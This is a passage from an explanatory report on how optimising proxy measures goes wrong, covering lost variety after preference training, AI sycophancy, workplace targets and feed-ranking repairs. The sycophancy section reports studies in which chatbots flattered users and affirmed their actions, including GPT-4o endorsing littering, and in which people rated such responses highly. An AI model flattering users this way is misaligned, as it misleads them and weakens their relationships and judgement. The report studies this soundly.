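Here α is the weight of typicality in the ratings and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the earlier model. Suppose the earlier model compares time to a river in 50% of its answers, to a thief in 30% and to a weaver in 20%.

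| α/β | River | Thief | Weaver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 2 | 78% | 17% | 5% |
| 4 | 92% | 7% | 1% |

All three metaphors are equally good in this example, so the training removed variety without improving quality. With a weaker penalty, it removes even more variety.

Zhang and colleagues tested when variety disappears using Tulu 3, an openly available family of models with a version from each stage of training. They asked each version to continue poems and measured how much its answers differed in meaning, from 0% for identical answers to 100% for the greatest possible variety.

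| Stage of training | Variety |
|---|---|
| Base model | 45.4% |
| After fine-tuning on example answers | 20.8% |
| After preference training | 10.8% |

Preference training almost halved the variety that remained after fine-tuning. But 24.6 of the 34.6 points of variety lost disappeared during fine-tuning, before the model learned from any preferences, so typicality bias in ratings can't explain the whole decline.

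A loss of variety is not inevitable either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that models can be less or more varied than the text they are meant to match, depending on the model and the data. But its review of earlier research reports that preference training has reduced variety.

Different companies' models can also give similar answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models 100 open-ended questions and collected 50 answers per question from each model. They converted the answers to numerical representations of their meaning and compared them on a scale where 1 means identical. When a single model answered the same question repeatedly, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote identical mottos for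 a social media page about success and wealth.

These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar people's answers would be. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out that answers to the same question naturally share a subject and some vocabulary. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% had a similarity above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so they do show extra similarity, but much less than the raw scores suggest. Neither study compared the models with people.

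Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. Time drew some of the least varied answers of the 12 subjects they tested, so this figure overstates the problem for a typical subject. An auditor should test many subjects and, if possible, collect human answers to the same questions.

Jiang and colleagues also compared reward models' scores with the average of 25 human ratings for each answer. The scores matched the average less well when people disagreed or when the answers were similar in quality. Some of this drop is to be expected, because a correlation usually weakens when the items differ little. But if a reward model ranks one of several equally good answers above the others, training tends to favour that answer.

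Users can recover some variety by changing how they word their requests. Zhang and colleagues asked models for five answers with a probability for each, a method they call verbalized sampling. In creative writing, this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking for one answer at a time. A simpler request may work nearly as well.

| Request | Variety of the jokes |
|---|---|
| One joke at a time | 1.83 |
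| A list of jokes | 2.93 |
| A list with probabilities | 3.01 |

Almost all of the gain in variety for jokes came from asking for a list, although asking for probabilities helped more with poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling performed about as well as requesting all the answers at once, or slightly worse. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting also reliably increased variety in newer models. So the models can still produce at least some of the variety, but a person who asks an ordinary question won't see it.

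### Effects that appear after the rating

Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google, argue in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that developers rely too heavily on what users prefer in the moment and neglect longer-term consequences. They call this *alignment myopia*. They discuss possible long-term harm to people's thinking, relationships, emotions and sense of identity, and say that behaviour encouraged by training is not the only cause of these harms.

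The best direct evidence concerns relationships. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In one case reported by The Decoder, someone asked whether they were wrong to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top-voted human answer said they should have taken it home, whereas GPT-4o said they weren't wrong and praised their intention to clean up.

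Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. The preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gives details of two of them. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read either a sycophantic or a more critical AI response. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. The table shows how the sycophantic groups differed from the others.

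| Outcome | Imagined dispute | Real dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −28% | −10% |
| Rating of the response's quality | +9% | +9% |

People gave higher ratings to the responses that made them less willing to apologise or put things right. A company that trained its model on those ratings would therefore reward harmful responses. This conflict between ratings and behaviour is stronger evidence for Denton and colleagues' argument than the high rate of sycophancy alone, which could come partly from the text used to train models before anyone rates their responses.

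The experiments measured what people intended to do, not whether they later apologised. In the real disputes, the researchers heard only one side, and some participants may have had good reasons not to make amends. The models that Cheng and colleagues tested in 2025 are no longer the newest, so the 49% figure may not apply to current chatbots.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed people for longer in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. Their five studies included 3,075 participants, and one followed a nationally representative US sample for three weeks. By the end, people who had used a sycophantic chatbot were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. They also reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions.

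When people could choose between styles of response, most preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because they thought its advice was better. OpenAI plans to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but if it measures only satisfaction with ChatGPT, it could record an improvement while users become less happy with their friends. An auditor therefore also needs to ask about users' lives outside the product.

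Learning involves a similar delay. In an invented example, students who practise with a chatbot get 95% of their exercises right, while students without one get 75%. A month later, on a test without help, the chatbot group scores 60% and the other group scores 70%. These chatbot users might have rated the chatbot highly after every exercise, because the loss appears only when they work alone.

Denton and colleagues cite Shen and Tamkin (2026) and Liu and colleagues (2026) to support the claim that relying on AI to fill a skill gap can create a false sense of competence and weaken real understanding. But they cite other evidence that AI can help people learn over time if its designers give students suitable guidance. Testing students without AI some time after the lessons is the best way to tell whether a particular tool helps or harms their learning.

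Their claims about society go further beyond the data. They suggest that widespread use could weaken norms of give and take, reduce people's contributions to shared knowledge, and make collective responses to public crises less likely. These are projections from effects on individuals, and a three-week experiment can't test them, for the same reason that changing a few people's feeds can't show what would happen if everyone's changed.

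### What user ratings are still good for

User ratings do catch real faults. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and users may notice problems that no test covers, such as a model misunderstanding a local expression. Lambert finds it less clear who regularly presses thumbs-up and why. An auditor can have independent experts review separate samples of thumbs-up and thumbs-down answers. If the experts agree with most of the thumbs-down ratings but find many flattering or inaccurate answers among the thumbs-up ones, the company has a reason to use the two kinds of rating differently.

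User ratings are only one of many reward signals that developers use. The others can protect a quality that ratings miss, but only if at least one of them measures it and has enough weight. OpenAI says its signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether they follow its published rules for model behaviour, which discourage sycophancy. Its April 2025 update weakened the influence of a signal that had restrained sycophancy.

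Some people benefit from the qualities that worry critics. Denton and colleagues cite research in which AI companions reduced loneliness, and note that practising a difficult conversation with a chatbot can make people more confident in the real one. They also warn against imposing a single idea of what is good on everyone. A blunt answer isn't always better than a kind one, and someone who has been blaming themselves unfairly may need reassurance.

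A company can check whether immediate ratings reward the right kind of reassurance by asking users about the same answer again after two weeks. This second survey should include people who gave no rating at first, and ask what users did with the advice as well as whether they liked it. If answers with a thumbs-up do no better than others in the second survey, the first rating is a poor guide to lasting value. When the advice is about a quarrel, neither survey includes the other person, so independent reviewers still need to judge whether the advice treated that person fairly.

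## Apply the checks to speed, cost and sentiment targets at work and in public services

Employers and public bodies often set targets for cost, speed and sentiment because they are easy to record. For each target, an auditor can ask what the organisation measured, what it wanted, what it lost, how anyone found out, and how strong the evidence is. The table lists the answers to the first two questions for the cases in this section.

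| Case | What the organisation measured | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| A risk score in US hospitals | A patient's medical spending | Patients who most need extra care |
| Klarna's customer-service chatbot | Minutes to resolve a query, and cost | Customers whose problems are solved |
| AI coding tools at a software company | Changes to the code per engineer | Useful, dependable software |
| Ratings in an online labour market | Stars | Workers who do good work |
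| Emotion scores in call centres | The sound of an agent's voice | Callers who are treated well |

### A health algorithm that predicted spending

Many US hospitals offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. This help is expensive, so they use commercial algorithms to choose who gets it. Hospitals and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people a year, according to industry estimates. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one of these tools in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), using 2013–2015 records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

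The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year, without using race as an input. The hospital automatically flagged the top 3% for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

The score forecast spending accurately for both groups but understated Black patients' health needs. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the score that triggered automatic flagging, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and doctors' treatment of Black patients.

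The researchers trained three new versions of the algorithm on the hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted. "Avoidable" costs are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays.

| What the algorithm predicts | Black share of flagged patients | Share of all chronic conditions found | Share of all costs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 10.5% | 16.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 13.0% | 14.2% |
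| Chronic conditions | 26.7% | 14.8% | 12.1% |

The middle row shows that a better-chosen proxy can improve an outcome it doesn't include. When the algorithm was trained on avoidable costs, it also found more of the chronic illness, although it was still predicting spending.

In a better-known result from the paper, a simulation that removed the bias raised the Black share of flagged patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. It replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. The replacements relied on how ill patients turned out to be, which no algorithm can know in advance, so the rise from 14.1% to 26.7% is a better guide to what retraining can achieve.

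Human review corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, and would have made up 18.3% if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

The researchers found the problem because they had medical records as well as scores. An audit that compared only predicted and actual spending would have passed the algorithm. The evidence is strong because the manufacturer found the same bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. When it tried predicting a mixture of health and cost, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients with the same scores fell by 84%. The study measured which patients were flagged, but it did not measure how much anyone's health suffered.

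These results describe the algorithm as it was when studied, and the 84% comes from a test, not from hospitals using the new version. In 2024, the US health department issued a rule requiring health-care providers and insurers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce the risk of discrimination from such tools. They had to comply by May 2025.

### Call centres and handling time

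Handling time is the average time an agent spends on each call. In *Statistical Analysis of a Telephone Call Center* (2005), Brown, Gans and colleagues found a surprising number of very short calls in the records of an Israeli bank. Some agents had been hanging up on customers to get extra rest. The researchers note that this often happens when incentives overemphasise short calls. These agents would have looked efficient if judged only by their average handling time, but a chart of individual call lengths showed the unusual number of very short calls.

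That was gaming, but handling time can mislead even if every agent is honest. An agent who is short of time may skip the explanation that would have saved the customer from calling again, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory of workers with several tasks would predict. If every call has the same chance of failing to solve the problem, and customers keep calling until it is solved, then:

minutes per solved problem = minutes per call / (1 − chance of another call)

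Suppose a call centre cuts its calls from 8 minutes to 6, and the chance that a call leads to another rises from 10% to 40% (invented numbers). Handling time per call falls by a quarter, but the time spent on each solved problem rises from 8.9 minutes to 10. Customers also queue more often. An auditor can check for this by linking calls from the same customer about the same problem.

### Klarna's chatbot

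Klarna, a Swedish payments company, launched a customer-service chatbot in early 2024 and announced the results after a month. According to the announcement, published in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, the chatbot had held 2.3 million conversations and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers resolved their queries in under 2 minutes instead of 11, repeat inquiries fell by 25%, and customers were as satisfied as they were with human agents.

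The figure for repeat inquiries matters because it addresses the main weakness of handling time. But all these numbers came from Klarna. OpenAI published some of the same claims, but it supplied the model, so this isn't independent confirmation. A Klarna spokesperson later told CX Dive that response times had improved by 82% and repeat issues had fallen by 25%. A drop from 11 minutes to 2 is 82%, so these may be the first month's results rather than new ones.

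In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had gone too far. He told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality" (Ivanova, 2025, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*). He promised customers would always be able to reach a person.

Klarna kept using AI, though people often describe this change as abandoning it. The new scheme had two freelance agents at the time. Klarna already relied on a few thousand outsourced agents, whom it hoped the scheme would eventually replace, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. Meanwhile, the chatbot had come to handle the work of 800 full-time staff, according to March's *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* (2025). In 2026, Siemiatkowski said he expected Klarna's own workforce to shrink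 from about 3,000 to under 2,000 by 2030, according to Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030*.

An average satisfaction score could have hidden the drop in quality. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of queries are simple and 20% are complex.

| Type of query | Satisfied with a human agent | Satisfied with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 80% | 90% |
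| Complex | 80% | 40% |
| All | 80% | 80% |

The chatbot is "on par" overall but fails most people with complex problems, much as hidden stratification concealed the X-ray classifier's failures. Siemiatkowski has since told an interviewer that AI often handles basic tasks more efficiently, while satisfaction with complex problems tends to be higher with a skilled person. To test this, an auditor would need Klarna's satisfaction scores for each type of query. The auditor would also need its definition of a resolved query, because the records may not distinguish a customer who gave up from one who got an answer.

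There is little independent evidence. In a single test of the chatbot, technology writer Gergely Orosz found that it recited the company's documents accurately and quickly passed him to a person. Fintech Takes examined Klarna's stock-market filing and found that customer service and operations cost $287 million in 2022, $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024. More than half of the drop came before the chatbot's launch, so the chatbot can't have caused all of it. Siemiatkowski has also admitted that Klarna's earlier phone menus and help pages weren't the best, so better help pages might have produced part of the gain.

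Klarna's case is therefore good evidence that its management came to believe the company had focused too much on cost. It doesn't show how far quality fell, because nobody outside the company has measured it.

### Twice as many changes to the code

Programmers usually submit each change to a shared codebase as a *pull request*, which colleagues can review before merging it. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

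| Measure | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

Output rose to 2.09 times its earlier level, but some of that increase may have had causes other than AI. He and colleagues compared developers with themselves before they used AI and with coworkers in the same month, and estimated that AI use was associated with output 1.46 times as high. Developers chose when and how much to use the tools, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

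The researchers looked for gaming and found little sign of it. If people had split their work into smaller pieces to raise the count, pull requests would have shrunk, but their median size grew from 35 to 61 lines. Longer working hours explained at most a fifth of the gain.

Human review still declined. The total number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. Reviewers coped mostly by approving more changes without comment, and the company moved much of the checking to software. Nobody gamed the target, but it didn't include review, so the company could meet it while people read less of the code.

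It is harder to tell whether the software got worse. A *revert* is a pull request that undoes an earlier change, usually because something went wrong. The share of pull requests that were reverts stayed flat or fell slightly, which counts against a sudden collapse in quality. But the number of reverts per developer rose to an estimated 1.4 times its earlier level, because developers submitted many more changes. Customers would notice more faults even if the percentage of changes containing one stayed the same. Bug fixes also grew faster than other work, but He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

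The researchers describe the merge rate as essentially flat, but the share of pull requests that didn't merge rose from 9% to 15%. Merging is also a weaker sign of quality once software does much of the approving. The study has no data on outages or on how hard the code will be to maintain, and the researchers say they can't rule out a loss of quality. An auditor could ask experienced engineers to check a random sample of changes that merged without human review, and compare the faults they find with those in human-reviewed changes of similar size.

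Human review may be scarce elsewhere too. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests people wrote with AI were closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code won approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members. A reviewer would be most likely to catch mistakes by these contributors, though the finding doesn't show that their code was worse.

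Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%. At those rates, each release takes more than twice as much activity as before. A company that counted activity would therefore greatly overestimate how much more software reached users. Releases are closer to the target but still don't measure the size or quality of what is released. According to a summary by MIT Sloan, downloads didn't rise to match, which suggests that the extra releases may not have met much demand.

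### Ratings that stop separating good from bad

Star ratings are supposed to help employers choose whom to hire. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden examined an online labour market where ratings rose over the years until nearly every worker had a high score. Employers knew that a poor public rating could hurt a worker's chances of getting future jobs, so many avoided giving one. As the average rose, anything below the top rating hurt those chances more, so employers became even more reluctant to give it.

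The rise could have meant that workers had improved. To test this, the researchers compared public ratings with employers' private feedback, which didn't rise in the same way. When the platform began publishing scores based on the private feedback, those scores started to rise too. Keeping a rating private can therefore preserve its value, but only while raters believe it won't hurt anyone.

An invented example shows how much information can disappear. Suppose half of the workers are good and half are poor.

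| | Before inflation | After inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Good workers' chance of five stars | 90% | 98% |
| Poor workers' chance of five stars | 30% | 85% |
| Chance that a worker with one five-star rating is good | 75% | 54% |
| Share of ratings below five stars | 40% | 8.5% |

Once ratings have inflated, a five-star rating predicts a worker's quality barely better than chance. A rating below five stars still strongly suggests a poor worker, but such ratings have become rare. A manager who sees only the rising average might conclude that the service is improving. An auditor can test the rating system by checking whether this year's scores predict an outcome such as rehiring or refunds as well as earlier scores did.

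### Scoring workers' emotions

Some employers replace customers' ratings with software that scores every call. In 2019, Kevin Roose of the New York Times reported that the insurer MetLife used a program called Cogito with about 1,500 call-centre staff. The program monitored calls and prompted agents who sounded tired, spoke too quickly or needed to show more empathy. MetLife said customer satisfaction had risen by 13%. This is a company's claim about its own system, and a comparison with randomly chosen agents who worked without the prompts would make it more convincing.

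The score measures how an agent sounds, but the goal is for callers to get help and feel respected. An agent can sound warm while giving the wrong answer, or sound flat while solving the problem. Outward signs are also a weak guide to emotion. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett et al., 2019) reviewed the evidence on faces and found that people express the same emotion in different ways, and that a scowl doesn't reliably mean anger. The review doesn't cover voices, but a company selling voice scores should have to show that its measure is more reliable.

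Even a fairly accurate program can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an agent is rude in 50 of 1,000 calls, and the software flags 80% of rude calls and 10% of the rest. It will flag 40 rude calls and 95 acceptable ones, so about 70% of its flags will be wrong. If a manager uses the flags to choose which calls to listen to, the errors waste some time. If the flags affect pay, agents have a reason to speak in ways that avoid them, and those with unusual accents or voices may unfairly lose pay.

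Since February 2025, EU law has banned AI systems that infer workers' emotions from their faces, voices or other biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban doesn't cover sentiment scores based only on the text of a message, so EU employers who use them still need to check whether the scores reflect what customers experienced.

### Skills that fade

A target for how quickly or accurately people work with AI doesn't show whether they could still do the work without AI. Any loss of that ability is a slow signal, and it may not appear until the AI fails or meets a case it can't handle.

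Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for it among 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The centres had introduced AI that highlights suspicious areas, but doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared the three months before the AI was introduced with the three months after.

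| Colonoscopies | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But the study was observational, and the patients before and after may have differed. The number of examinations in the data also rose by 74%, from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been more tired or had less time.

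The last row shows that detection with AI was lower than before the AI arrived, although this kind of software usually helps doctors find more adenomas. Something else may therefore have lowered detection in both groups. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, though it may be long enough for them to start relying on the highlights. Comparing them with doctors at similar centres that didn't introduce AI would help separate these explanations.

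Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which early productivity gains came with a gradual loss of expertise. The longer period makes the study more relevant to slow effects, but they give no figures for the loss. Convincing evidence would need to include the specialists' error rates without AI at the start and end of the year, and ideally those of colleagues who never used it. If specialists feel their judgement has dulled, that is a reason to run this test, but it can't replace it. Denton and colleagues also point out that people need the same expertise to supervise the AI, so losing it could make the AI's mistakes harder to catch.

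A hospital can check for this by scheduling some sessions without AI from the start and recording their detection rates separately. If those sessions would fall below an acceptable standard of care, doctors can review old recordings with known diagnoses instead.

### A speed target that also improved service

In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. The main measure, problems resolved per hour, rose by 15% on average. Ending a call before solving the problem can improve an agent's handling time, but it doesn't count as a resolution.

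Several outcomes outside that measure also improved. Customers were more polite and less likely to ask for a manager. The gains were largest for moderately rare problems, which agents seldom saw but which appeared often enough in the assistant's training data. When the assistant stopped working, agents who had used it still performed better than they had before using it, which suggests they had learned from its suggestions.

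The company introduced the assistant gradually, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those still waiting, although it wasn't assigned at random. Less experienced agents became faster and better. The most experienced and skilled agents got slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. Even this small drop could be important if these agents handle the hardest cases or if the assistant learns from their conversations.

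## Choose a repair and test it

Once the auditor knows which kinds of evidence a service is losing, they can rule out some repairs. For example, surveying users won't help a group if the feed never shows content that matches its interests.

| What the service is losing | Repairs to try first | Evidence that the repair works |
|---|---|---|
| Rare signals | Exploration, and minimum standards for particular groups | Better results for those groups |
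| Slow signals | Holdbacks, and surrogates checked against later outcomes | A difference that lasts for months |
| Hard-to-measure signals | Surveys and human judgement | Better answers to a question that the ranking doesn't use |
| Something nobody has identified | Limits on how far and how fast the optimiser can go | Fewer serious problems discovered after release |

### Floors and holdbacks

Briefly showing users unfamiliar items, as in the model with popular and niche items, can identify those whom the ranking neglects. The service can then set a floor for them, a minimum that the optimiser can't go below. For example, the news app might guarantee one council report a day to every reader who follows local politics.

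Floors help because optimisation tends to push whatever the proxy omits down to its minimum. The proxy in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's four-attribute recommender omits content diversity and community well-being. The table shows the result of full optimisation when designers set the same floor for both.

| Floor for each omitted attribute | Final level of each measured attribute | Final utility |
|---|---|---|
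| 0 | 7.07 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 20.0 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 16.0 |

A well-being floor of 3 recovers most of the loss, although the best level is 5. A floor of 7 leaves so little for revenue and engagement quality that utility falls again. To use a floor, the designers need only a measure good enough to show when well-being has fallen too low, not a precise one.

A service can also cap exposure to something harmful. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2021 paper on a change to YouTube's recommender that aimed to reduce the amount of "unhealthy" content watched by the most exposed 5% of users, rather than by the average user.

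For slow signals, a company can withhold a year's changes from one group of users and record how well its surrogates predicted the long-term results. Suppose a surrogate predicted that three changes to notifications would raise retention by 2, 1 and 1 points, but holdbacks showed effects of 0, −1 and 0. The company should stop using that surrogate for notifications, even if it predicts the effects of faster pages well.

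### Predict survey answers for everyone

Users answer survey questions about a tiny fraction of the items they see. To use surveys in ranking, a service asks about a random sample of items, then trains a model to predict the answers from information about the item, the user and the user's engagement. The model predicts an answer for every candidate item, and the ranking formula adds this prediction to its other terms.

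In the invented feed, the argumentative post scored 0.60 and the useful guide 0.30. Suppose the model predicts a 20% chance that this user would say the post was worth their time, and a 70% chance for the guide. If the survey term has a weight of 1, the post's total rises to 0.80 and the guide's to 1.00, so the guide comes first.

Five of the seven platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' meeting already used surveys of this kind. One reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with real answers, so they explained about 4% of the variation. Such a model will often be wrong about a particular post, but it can still help when there are many to choose from. Suppose a user would consider 40% of the available posts worth their time. If the predictions are normally distributed and linearly related to the answers, about 57% of the posts in the top tenth by prediction would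 be worth the user's time.

The real gain could be smaller. Some people say yes to nearly everything, and a model can raise its correlation by recognising them without getting better at ranking the posts each person sees. An auditor should therefore check how well the predictions distinguish between items that the same user rated.

Facebook's internal tests suggest that even imperfect predictions can change what people see. In a 15-day test in 2020, the company ranked political content partly by users' predicted answers to a "worth your time" question, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Although the question didn't mention accuracy, users' answers carried some information about it. The test was too short to show whether publishers of misinformation would learn to do well on the new measure.

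Another Facebook model predicted whether a user would dislike a post, using feedback such as clicks on the X in its corner. People used negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones, so the model had to generalise from a rare signal. According to a 2022 analysis, including its predictions in the ranking raised "worth your time" survey answers by 3.3%, answers that posts helped people understand political issues by 3.9%, and answers that they led to useful political discussions by 4.3%. The prevalence of "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8% to 10%. These results are better evidence than a drop in dislikes would have been, because the model learned from dislikes and the company judged it partly by surveys.

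The evidence about retention is weaker. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey predictors correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this. The wording of the survey also mattered. Participants in the meeting said that users almost always answer 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, which makes it hard to separate good items from excellent ones. YouTube has used a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", with three favourable options in between.

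### Reward approval from both sides

A post can earn a high average score by delighting one group and repelling another. *Bridging-based ranking* favours items that people on different sides of a divide approve of. A simple version scores each post by its approval in whichever group likes it less. With invented numbers, two political posts might compare like this:

| Post | Approval on the left | Approval on the right | Average | Bridging score |
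|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attack on a politician | 60% | 4% | 32% | 4% |
| An explanation of a new tax | 30% | 28% | 29% | 28% |

Real systems have used more complicated versions. In 2020, Facebook found that comments with engagement from a politically diverse audience tended to be much higher quality than those with engagement from one side. They attracted less engagement with bullying and more helpful and respectful language. Twitter used a similar idea in Birdwatch, now Community Notes, where users write notes correcting misleading posts. Notes supported by people who usually disagree scored higher for helpfulness and correcting false information. Both results concern short comments or notes, so they don't show that the method would work as well for a whole feed.

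Experiments on feeds have mostly reduced hostile content instead. The News Minute describes a 2025 experiment that re-ranked people's feeds on X to show fewer posts expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes. Participants' feelings towards their political opponents improved by more than 2 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers argued that a shift of this size would normally take about three years in the general population, though that comparison doesn't show how long the improvement lasts. Re-ranking also reduced polarisation in the six-month Prosocial Ranking Challenge. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* cites early evidence that demoting antidemocratic posts did not measurably reduce engagement.

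Bridging can make the loss of rare signals worse. If 80% of disabled readers value a guide to wheelchair access and 10% of other readers do, its bridging score is 10%. A service should therefore limit bridging to subjects where division is the problem, such as politics, and use exploration or floors to protect content for small groups.

### Give users control

Services can also let people change their own feeds with controls such as "see less like this", muted words or a choice between ranked and chronological order. Most platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that at most a few percent of people use controls other than following accounts. A study of Twitter in 2022 estimated that between 1% and 10% of users had opted out of the ranked feed.

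Low use of a setting doesn't prove that people are content with the default. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, only 0.72% of people chose to hide the number of likes on posts when they had to turn the setting on. When Meta hid the numbers by default, 35% left them hidden. If only 0.72% preferred hidden counts, nearly everyone else should have switched them back on. One platform found that making controls more prominent or prompting people to use them could increase their use up to tenfold.

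The people who do use controls provide good evidence of quality, but some use them to attack others. Researchers have found Twitter users reporting posts to benefit themselves or a cause. Some platforms limit how much one person's reports count, or give less weight to reports from people who have misused them.

A more ambitious control lets people choose the values their feed promotes, as in the two experiments in *Value Alignment*. The system multiplies the strength of each value in a post by the user's weight for that value and adds the results. The weights came from a questionnaire in one experiment, while in the other people adjusted the weights themselves and watched their own X feeds change.

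Participants then saw the value-based feed and the usual one without labels and tried to identify which was which. They could tell them apart. This became harder as the feed combined more values, but the difficulty eventually levelled off. Across 188 feeds, the average Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.06, which means that they put a random pair of posts in the same order about 53% of the time, barely more than by chance. But someone can recognise their values in a feed and still regret the time they spent on it, so a company would need a longer trial with questions about regret before calling the feed an improvement.

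### Remove the ranking

Another option is to switch to a chronological feed of followed accounts. Cunningham and colleagues report that the long experiments that found large drops in use also found lower quality.

| Service | Change in use with a roughly chronological feed | Change in low-quality content |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2020 | 20% less time | Share of views going to untrustworthy content up 70% |
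| Instagram, 2020 | 10% less time | Share of views going to untrustworthy content up 20% |
| Twitter, from 2016 | About 38% fewer posts seen per day | Rate of "marginally abusive" posts up about 8% |

People spent 20% less time on Facebook, but the share of untrustworthy content they saw rose by 70%. If the number of posts they saw also fell by 20%, they still saw about 36% more untrustworthy content in total (0.8 × 1.7 = 1.36).

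These results don't show that engagement-based ranking improves quality, because the ordinary feeds also included terms that demoted poor content, and the chronological feeds lost at least some of them. A chronological feed also has a proxy, recency, which rewards frequent posting. An account that posts 20 times a day gets 20 times as many places in the feed as one that posts once. A company could instead keep its quality terms and reduce the weight on engagement, but these experiments didn't test that.

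The drop in time spent isn't necessarily bad for users either. *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Meta and other companies have repeatedly said engagement declines without ranking, and suggests that less scrolling might benefit society. Lower retention is a more serious objection than less time spent, but Twitter users in Milli and colleagues' study said they preferred the political posts in their chronological feed.

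*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on what happens when people switch feeds. In 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active US users of X to a chronological or a ranked feed for seven weeks. Some participants had to change feeds and others kept their existing one, so the researchers could separately measure the effects of turning the ranking on and turning it off.

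Turning the ranking on increased engagement and moved users' political opinions in a conservative direction. The News Minute reports that these users became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues favoured by Republicans, such as crime and immigration. They also became 7.4 points less likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, positively. Turning the ranking off had little effect on people's views.

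Part of the explanation is that the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues found that people kept following these accounts after ranking was turned off, so a chronological feed still showed their posts. The finding also changes how to read earlier studies that turned ranking off and found no political effect. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* explains that those studies couldn't show whether ranking had already influenced their participants.

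The experiment tested one platform's algorithm in one country and detected no effect on which party people supported. The conservative direction may be specific to X in 2023. More important for a repair, removing the ranking may not undo its effects. A company that wants to undo them could also ask users to review the accounts they have followed since joining the ranked feed.

### Australia's law on default feeds

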